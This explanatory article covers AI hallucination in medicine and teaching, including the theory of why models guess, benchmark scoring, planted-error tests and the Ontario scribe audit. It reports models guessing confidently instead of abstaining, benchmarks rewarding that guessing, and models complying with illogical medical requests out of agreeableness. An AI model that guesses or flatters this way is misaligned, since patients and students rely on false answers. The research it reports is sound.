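# Hallucination by Generative AI in Healthcare and Education, and Requirements to Validate Its Outputs against Clinical Standards

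## What hallucination is and where generative AI is used in care and teaching

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is model output that looks sound but is false or unsupported by its source material. A chatbot may name a drug that does not exist, a medical note may contain a symptom the patient never mentioned, and a homework summary may reverse the main point of the assigned article. Such errors read as smoothly as the correct text around them, and people in clinics, homes and classrooms act on them. One proposed remedy is output validation, which means showing that a system's output meets a stated professional standard.

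Most of these systems are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a statistical program that developers fit to a very large body of text. Given a prompt, it computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. NIST, the US federal standards institute, regards false output as a natural result of this design, because a prediction based on patterns in the training text may not be accurate. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), from the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, describes features that matter when checking such a system. The training sets are so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them, and the same input can yield different outputs. Companies also adapt one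 general model to many products, so a hospital's note-taking software and a homework helper may share the same underlying model.

### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

The word "hallucination" has two senses. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls them factuality hallucination, where the output conflicts with knowledge about the world, and faithfulness hallucination, where it departs from the material in the prompt.

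*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates factual hallucination with a model that recommends "Penmerol", a medicine that does not exist. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a classroom equivalent, the claim that the "Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed, was hunted to extinction in 1885. A reader needs knowledge from outside the conversation to catch either error.

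Hallucination can also mean output that contradicts its source or adds to it. When developers in Taiwan tested a tool for drafting nursing handover notes, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had entered in the source record, according to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*. In a classroom, a pupil might ask for a summary of an article on the approval of the first Ebola vaccine and receive one that says the regulator rejected it. An output can also add to its source without contradicting it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a summary of an article about Paris that adds a sentence about the city's enormous rainforest. Contradictions are often easier to find because a reader or a program can compare the two texts, while checking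 an addition may require other sources.

An output can be a hallucination in one sense and not the other. The patient in Taiwan may have had the temperature that the model produced, but the entry would still be a hallucination because nothing in the record supported it. A summary that accurately repeats a textbook's mistake is faithful to its source but factually wrong. Some researchers would therefore use the word "hallucination" only for unsupported content and treat factual accuracy as a separate matter. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) supports this usage and warns that differences in scores between tests partly reflect differences in definition. Hallucination rates in medicine are also hard to interpret without knowing the definition used. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content as a medical hallucination, while Asgari,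 Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, count only information that is absent from the input.

A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something outright, such as a finding, a drug, a reference or an event. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences in AI-drafted clinical notes, of which 82 were fabrications. Others negated a fact or made unsupported claims about cause.

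NIST prefers the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". It uses the word for both senses, and for output that contradicts the model's own earlier statements. It also notes that some commenters object that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. But "confabulation" is also a clinical term, for the false memories that some patients with brain damage report in good faith, so changing the name does not entirely remove the comparison.

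### Omission and unsuitable advice

An omission is something the output should have contained but does not. For hospital discharge instructions, *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* narrows this to information in the reference text that the patient needs for safe care. Some classifications, including the one in the review *Large language models in healthcare*, count omission as hallucination. The review notes that leaving out a contraindication (a reason a patient must not have a treatment) may do as much harm as inventing something.

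Hallucinations and omissions may be equally harmful, but there are good reasons to count them separately. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions of 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts. These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added together. The errors also differ for reviewers, who can see and question an invented symptom but have nothing in the note to alert them to a missing allergy.

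Advice can also be correct in general but wrong for a particular patient. Kim and colleagues cite a test question about a woman 28 weeks pregnant with suspected Lyme disease, for whom a model recommended tetracycline. Tetracyclines do treat Lyme disease, but they are a poor choice in pregnancy, and amoxicillin would have been safe and effective. Kim and colleagues define hallucination broadly and count this answer as one. Under the narrower definition it is not, because "tetracyclines treat Lyme disease" is neither false nor invented, and the error is that the drug was unsuitable for this patient. The difference between unsuitable advice and hallucination is sometimes small. If a model recommends amoxicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, the advice is unsuitable; if it also states that the patient has no allergies, that statement is a hallucination.

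### Who uses these systems, and who reads the output first

Very large numbers of people ask general-purpose chatbots about health. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its hazards for 2026. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research group, found in May 2026 that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Other surveys used different measures. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% had done so in the past year. The Pew Research Center, as PBS reported, had found the previous October that about two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least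 sometimes, compared with about 85% who got it from health care providers.

Often the only person who reads a chatbot's answer is the person who asked the question. Kim and colleagues point out that patients may lack the expertise to assess medical advice, and that false medical statements tend to use the right vocabulary. In a KFF survey, 44% of adults were not too confident or not at all confident that they could tell true from false in health information from chatbots. Monthly users were more confident than the rest (69% against 51%). KFF measured confidence, not accuracy, so it is unclear whether practice helps people spot errors or confident people simply use chatbots more. Some people also have no professional to ask afterwards. Among those who used AI for health information, 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider.

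The most common uses in clinics involve documents. An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the medical note. The American Medical Association surveyed US physicians in January and February 2026, and 28% used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes (*2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 2026). The clinician who held the consultation reads the draft first and is among the people best placed to judge it because they heard the conversation.

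A summary of an existing record is harder to judge. The share of physicians who used AI to summarise charts rose from 12% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. The first reader is again a clinician, but often one who wants the summary because they have no time to read the record, which they would have to open to verify the summary. Physicians also use AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%) and for draft replies to patients' messages (19%). A clinician should see these before they go out, but the patient who receives the instructions or the reply has far less to compare them with.

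Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. In the AMA's survey, 17% of physicians used AI to assist diagnosis, and 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, three times the 2024 share. 72% used AI for at least one task. The AMA's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

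The clinician reads this output first and can recognise a gross error. But clinicians consult such tools when they do not know the answer themselves, which makes errors harder for them to spot. For example, ECRI asked a chatbot whether an electrosurgical return electrode, the pad that carries current safely out of the body during an operation, could be placed over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot said yes, although this placement would put the patient at risk of burns.

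In education, the first person to read an AI's output is often the student. RAND, a US research organisation, found that the share of middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December (eSchool News, 2026). Pew's figure for US teenagers in autumn 2025 was 54% (Angelo, 2026, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*). Stanford's annual AI Index reports that four in five US students use AI for schoolwork (Constantin, 2026, *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*). In a German survey of 1,200 people aged 12 to 19, three quarters of the AI users, or roughly 69% of the whole sample, used it for homework or learning (EconoTimes, *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications*).

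How well a student can judge the output depends on the task. RAND's respondents used AI to look up answers, get explanations, brainstorm and revise their writing. A student who asks for a revision of an essay can compare it with their own draft, but one who asks why the Roman Republic fell would have to check the explanation against a textbook.

When teachers use AI to prepare lessons, they read the draft worksheet or quiz before students do and can usually judge it within their own subject, though an error they miss reaches a whole class. Estimates of how many teachers use AI differ widely. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 59% of US school educators had used AI tools in the previous year. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, found that 85% of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year,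 according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). The higher figure is the older one, so growth in use cannot explain the gap, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use held steady over the past year. The surveys probably differ in whom they asked and what they counted as use. Only about half of the teachers in the 2024–25 survey had received any training or information about AI from their school, and Constantin reports that half of schools have no AI policy.

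### Standards, output checks and system tests

Judging whether an output is wrong requires a reference to compare it with. In medicine, that reference is the clinical standard, which can take several forms. A guideline is a professional body's published recommendation on how to treat a condition. A drug label is the official text on a medicine's uses, doses and dangers. The patient's record, or the transcript of a consultation, shows what people found and said. When no document settles the question, the standard is the judgment of qualified clinicians, usually a panel.

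The right standard to check against depends on the error. A reader can catch the invented temperature by checking the patient's record, but needs a list of real medicines to catch "Penmerol". Catching the error in the tetracycline advice takes both the record, which shows the pregnancy, and the label or the guideline. Guidelines also go out of date, so an output can match a standard that doctors no longer follow. In teaching, outputs can be checked against the textbook, the set text and the curriculum, though these are looser standards.

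Asgari and colleagues combined two of these standards. For each note, two of the 50 doctors they recruited compared every sentence with the transcript and marked anything the transcript didn't support as a hallucination. The reviewers also looked for omissions by judging which sentences in the transcript were clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. When the two reviewers disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

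Validation can apply a standard to one output or to a whole system. In an output check, software or a person examines a single output before anyone relies on it. The Taiwanese hospitals required such a check for each handover note, which a nurse had to review, correct and confirm before it became final. The developers still judged the remaining risk with vital signs unacceptable, and *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that they removed the model from that task and had the software display the patient's readings directly.

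A system test examines a whole product on many cases, before release or at intervals afterwards. The study by Asgari and colleagues was a system test, although its doctors read individual sentences. It put 18 set-ups through 25 consultations each and compared the error counts. One change of prompt cut major hallucinations from four to one. Another set-up, in which the model first extracted facts from the transcript and then wrote the note, produced 25. An FDA (2026) discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI describes a similar kind of examination, with benchmarking and clinical confirmation before a device reaches patients and monitoring in proportion to risk afterwards.

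A system test measures how often a tool hallucinates. Across all 18 set-ups, good and bad, the 191 hallucinated sentences came to about two for every five notes, but a doctor cannot tell from that figure whether a particular note contains one. An output check can find the sentence, but it requires someone's time or a second piece of software. Its result holds only for that note, because the same model may produce a different note from the same consultation. In the AMA's survey, 88% of physicians rated it important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time; they were asking for system tests. A rule that requires "validation" without specifying which procedure could oblige a hospital to commission one study before purchase, or to have a clinician sign every note.

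## Why language models state things that are false

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining they fit it to a large collection of text, and in post-training they adjust it to give useful answers, often with the aim of reducing hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why false statements survive both stages. The paper argues that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the collection is true, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing over saying "I don't know". Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

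"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese company. The model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Models also build on false details in a question and draw wrong conclusions from correct facts. Much of the medical evidence concerns these two failures, which the mathematics only partly covers.

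### Errors from error-free text

A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so a person or model that has not seen the date can only guess.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are true ones from the source of the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, the rule is to label a statement "valid" when its probability is above 1/|E| and "error" when it is not. The theorem then says:

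error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's output is above the threshold and how often real text is. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of sorting mistake. When the model labels a falsehood valid, it writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|. The same falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in sorting. When the model labels a truth an error, it has given that truth too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability has gone to other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are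 false because falsehoods far outnumber truths.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If a perfectly calibrated model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements as valid or invalid, at least 19.5% of its answers about birthdays will be false (twice 10%, less 2/364).

A second theorem predicts the error rate from the training text, using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then about one in five further birthdays from the same sources would belong to someone whose birthday is not in the training text. A model that imitates its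 training text supplies a date anyway, and the date is almost always wrong.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as a hallucination rate of at least 20% when 20% of the facts appear only once in the training data. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts 2/364, the calibration error δ and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the bound is about 18% for 100 million birthdays and about 8% for one million, so the 20% figure is close to the exact bound only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship.

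Models are therefore more likely to get rare facts wrong. They seldom get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it often. The dose of a rarely used drug, a finding from a single case report or the history of one village school may appear in that text once or not at all. A hospital's internal protocol or a teacher's own handout is probably not there, and a model asked about it without being given the document can only produce something typical of such documents.

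The theorem does not explain invented references, one of the best-known errors. Published works tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' bibliographies, so few of them should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues concede this and suggest that the errors occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem has two further limits, so it doesn't prove that hallucination can't be fixed. It applies to models straight after pretraining, and it doesn't rule out a model that makes no errors but is badly calibrated in the technical sense. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed list, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would be badly calibrated but would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point, that errors are avoidable because a model can abstain.

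The other limit is how the theory defines a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, does not distinguish true statements from false ones. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper does consider falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text contains none. Real collections contain errors and half-truths, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates as a result. For example, if thousands of web pages still repeat a superseded treatment guideline, a model can learn their text correctly and still give the wrong treatment.

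### Scoring that rewards a guess

Developers could in principle use post-training to teach a model to abstain whenever its answer is uncertain. Most of the tests they compete on discourage this, because a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

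A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A guess now earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average. Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that this is positive exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The examiner can thus choose the confidence below which a guess loses points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints this value as 2.)

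| Chance that the answer is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Most AI benchmarks do not penalise wrong answers, unlike India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, or the American SAT in the past. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one might score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

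Ranking models by accuracy alone can place a model that guesses above one that abstains, as happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but it made more than three times as many errors. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from its abstentions. When both models were told to make their best guess, it scored slightly higher than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

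For the *Nature* version they also tried a simple safeguard on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With the scoring rule written into the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. (At zero the second step chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

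This experiment shows that the scoring rule changes which version of a model ranks highest. It did not involve training models under different rules, so the claim that benchmarks cause hallucination rests on the reasonable assumption that developers build what scores well. Telling the models the penalty for wrong answers did not make them cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Kalai and colleagues also note that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

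### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six fields, including health. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

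Its "hallucination rate" has an unusual definition, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives as incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not correct:

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer. It is not the share of all answers that are false.

By this measure, the leading models of late 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis's post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Gemini 4 Argon scored 4%, as did Carbon at medium effort in the Artificial Analysis table. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes next at 8%, which is unlikely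 to be because it knows more than larger models.

A model can have a high hallucination rate but make few errors overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark, answering 79% of questions correctly, with a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it must have answered about 12% of questions wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, or roughly 57%.

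A hypothetical model that answers only 40% of the questions correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4% would get 2.4% of them wrong and leave most of the rest unanswered. With a penalty of 3 per error, Fable 5.2 still scores higher, with 43 points to about 33. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 falls to −29 and the hypothetical model scores about 18. A student revising for a quiz would sensibly choose Fable 5.2, but someone checking a paediatric drug dose with nobody to verify the answer would be safer with the more cautious model.

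Each question in the benchmark needs a known answer, so its results reveal little about questions with no settled answer, which are common in medicine and teaching. Two guidelines may differ on when to start a treatment, and historians still argue over why the Roman Republic fell. A single confident answer to such a question is misleading even if some experts hold it, while "I don't know" leaves out what the experts agree on. A useful reply explains the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple and leaves out hedged answers. Some questions have no available answer, such as those about an unlisted birthday or the result of a blood test that nobody ordered. Accuracy scoring doesn't penalize guesses on those questions either.

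### False details in the question

So far the user has asked a question with no mistakes in it, and the model has lacked the answer. In practice, questions also contain mistakes. A referral letter may name the wrong test, or a pupil may ask about a battle that never took place.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) from the Mount Sinai health system in New York tested whether six models would elaborate on invented medical details. They wrote 300 short patient cases, which physicians validated, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail, which happened in 66% of outputs on average. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate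 falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to choose the most probable words each time, a common method for improving reliability, made no significant difference.

A newer model was not safer by default. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found that it adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single warning prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. The size of the drop suggests that GPT-5 could often detect a problem with the detail but did not act on it without a prompt. The warning could also make a model treat genuine but rare findings as suspect, which this test cannot measure because every case contains a fake detail.

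Both experiments tested the systems of 2025, which predate the current models. Their percentages apply to cases that contain a planted error, not to ordinary consultations. The harm in practice depends on how often real notes and questions contain such errors and on whether the product includes a warning.

Later work tests models with other kinds of misleading input. In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to plant errors in realistic medical conversations and to write misleading questions about case reports, and 60 physicians checked the results. In one conversation, the assistant has already told a patient with severe chest pain and sweating to rest at home, and the patient asks how best to do so. The model should urge emergency care instead of answering the question. Another item asks how a tumour's "CRHI" should guide treatment, although no such index exists.

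Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest hallucination rate of the models they tested, at 29.1%, and the highest rate was 59.0%. Invented data and non-existent guidelines misled all of the models. These rates count failed marking criteria, about four per case, so they are not comparable with the Mount Sinai percentages. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 questions on orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They object that a plain count of hallucinations gives a made-up citation the same weight as a made-up treatment protocol.

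Language models seem to accept false claims partly because of how the claims are written. Eyal Klang, one of the Mount Sinai researchers, says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that a claim's wording affects these models more than its correctness, so a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note can pass for standard care. Another reason is agreeableness. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to object. Further training on such requests improved the responses.

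When a summary repeats an error planted in the record, comparing the two will not expose it. Classrooms have a milder form of this problem, because the student who supplied the false premise is also the first to read the answer, and will find that it confirms what they already believed. The medical experiments did not include a comparable test with pupils' questions, so the size of the effect in teaching is unknown.

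### Wrong conclusions from the right facts

A model can give a false answer even when the question contains all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

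Kim and colleagues looked for clinical hallucinations in models' responses to published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put the events of a case in order, interpret its laboratory results and propose diagnoses. Physicians marked each hallucinated passage and recorded its type and risk to the patient. One model, for instance, misreported an irregular pulse among a patient's emergency department findings.

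The choice of tasks helps to separate faulty reasoning from missing knowledge. Proposing a diagnosis requires medical knowledge from outside the record, but putting events in order mostly does not, because the record lists what happened and when. A model that places a symptom after the treatment given for it has misread or mishandled facts in the record. This error is serious because clinicians often use the order of events to tell whether a drug caused a symptom or was given to treat it.

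If faulty reasoning is a large part of the problem, asking a model to write out its steps should help. Kim and colleagues tested this on Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical hallucination. Newer models, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were highly resistant to hallucination without step-by-step prompting and made moderate but consistent gains with it. Older models, including some built for medicine, often had low resistance without it. Extra medical training evidently did not guarantee reliability, although the comparison also mixes old models with new ones.

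Supplying facts from a search also reduced hallucinations, but less so when a model could not easily reconcile the retrieved text with what it had already learned. Hallucinations persisted under every method. Clinicians surveyed in several countries also reported encountering hallucinations when they used these models. The safeguards they considered important included human oversight and training, as well as technical transparency.

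Written-out steps are useful in teaching, where the method matters as much as the result. A student can compare each line of a worked solution with the textbook and may find the error. But a student who has not yet mastered the method can easily copy a wrong step from a fluent derivation without noticing it.

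## Invented details in medical records

An AI scribe handles a consultation in two stages. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript. The clinician then corrects the draft and signs it into the patient's record. Other clinicians then rely on the note, as do programs that summarise charts or pick out patients for screening. A false detail can enter at either stage, and later readers did not hear the conversation.

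### From speech to draft

Speech recognition can invent text before the language model has drafted anything. In *Careless Whisper*, Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran recorded speech through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were explicitly harmful, for example by describing violence. Whisper invented more text for speakers with long pauses, such as people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Consultations also contain long silences, while a doctor examines the patient or types. The tests date from 2023, so the 1% rate can't be assumed to hold for current software.

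AI scribes can fill gaps in a recording with invented details. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so an entry like this could lead them to withhold it. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A third note replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. That looks like a mishearing, although the study does not separate transcription errors from drafting errors.

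One of the three products, Scribe A, received transcripts instead of audio, so its errors must have come from drafting. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Scribe A recorded the splint as applied. It also repeatedly left out diagnoses that the clinician had stated aloud. Fox and colleagues confirmed at least one error in 21% of Scribe A's notes, compared with 40% and 42% for the two products that listened to audio. Speech recognition may account for part of that gap, but the products differ in other ways, and Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them.

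Some drafting errors misrepresent details that did come up in the consultation. For telephone consultations, two of the products recorded patients' own descriptions as physical examination findings, although no examination could have taken place. One note recorded an ECG (a heart tracing) as performed in the clinic that day, when the patient still had to book it. A doctor who skims such a note will recognise the details from the conversation, and may notice the error less readily than a drug that nobody mentioned.

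### What later readers inherit

In 2025 a healthy London man in his twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that the false diagnosis came from a summary by Annie, an Anima Health tool that summarises documents arriving at a doctor's practice and suggests codes for them. The man had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary left this out and instead recorded chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the source as "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

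During the human review that the practice required, a member of staff spotted the mistakes and began to correct them, but accidentally saved the original version to the record. An NHS representative called this a one-off case of human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both accounts can be true, since the software invented the diagnosis and a person filed it. The screening invitation presumably followed from the false diagnosis, which came to light because a nurse at a routine blood test asked the patient about his diabetes.

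Clinicians often reuse text from earlier notes, which spreads errors further. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which duplication between successive hospital notes was 54% to 78%. A false allergy that appears in five notes looks better supported than one that appears once, even if all five entries came from the same draft.

Software that faithfully summarizes a chart will likewise repeat any false diagnosis in it. It may also elaborate on the error, as models often did with the planted findings in the Mount Sinai experiments. A false finding that an earlier program added to the record can have the same effect as a planted one.

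### The Ontario audit

Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, keeps a list of approved AI scribes that doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists in the province can buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how 20 vendors got onto that list.

Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings of a health professional talking to a patient. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes and submitted the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. They found inaccuracies in the notes of all 20 vendors that won approval.

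Nine of the 20 systems fabricated content. Some added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Others wrote "no masses found", or that the patient had anxiety, when the recordings contained neither. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of those missed them in both.

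These errors had little effect on approval because of how Supply Ontario scored the bids. A bid could earn up to 530 points and needed 371 to pass. Accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, less than 4% of the total, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still reached 437 points. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

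The products may also be worse than the test results suggest. Vendors generated the notes without evaluators watching and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditors note that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times or altered the notes, and they recommend live demonstrations.

In the audit, nine of 20 systems fabricated details in at least one note. Each system was tested on two recordings, so the share of notes containing a fabrication may be lower than 45%. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between 9 and 18 of them (23% to 45%) contained a fabrication. Eleven systems missed mental-health details in one note and six missed them in both, for a total of 23 of the 40 notes (58%).

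The audit does not establish how often Ontario doctors see such errors in ordinary practice, and an exact count per note would not change that. All the systems were tested on the same two recorded conversations, so a single unclear drug name could have caused most of the 12 drug errors. Two recordings also can't represent the range of accents, complaints and background noise in real clinics. The audit is still good evidence that the approved products made serious errors of several kinds on a simple test, and that the purchasing process failed to exclude those products.

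The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors arose while the province was evaluating the scribes. "That's not actually in operational use with doctors," he told reporters, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The evaluators did find the errors during that process, and the auditors did not trace any of them to a patient. But the 20 systems later won approval, and doctors have been able to buy them under the arrangement since April 2025. The Auditor General, Shelley Spence, said that her own doctor had used a scribe during a recent visit and that she had asked the doctor to look over the transcript afterwards, according to the radio station CJME. The products may have improved since the audit. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting where Spence presented the audit noted that its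 findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025.

Doctors' own review is the main safeguard in Ontario. In its guidelines, OntarioMD tells doctors to check each note by hand, but the scribes did not have to include a step for doctors to confirm they had done so. The Auditor General of Ontario recommends that vendors build in a compulsory attestation, a recorded statement by the user that they have reviewed the note. Supply Ontario agreed but promised only to work with vendors on whether this would be feasible in future purchases. An attestation would show that a doctor had confirmed reviewing the note, but not how carefully they had read it. It might not have helped in the London case, where a reviewer read the summary, found the errors and saved the wrong version.

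The auditors wanted the scoring to give more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias. Supply Ontario disagreed, saying that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave these matters appropriate weight. However, vendors met the mandatory criteria by declaring that they complied. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases, citing security and privacy but not accuracy.

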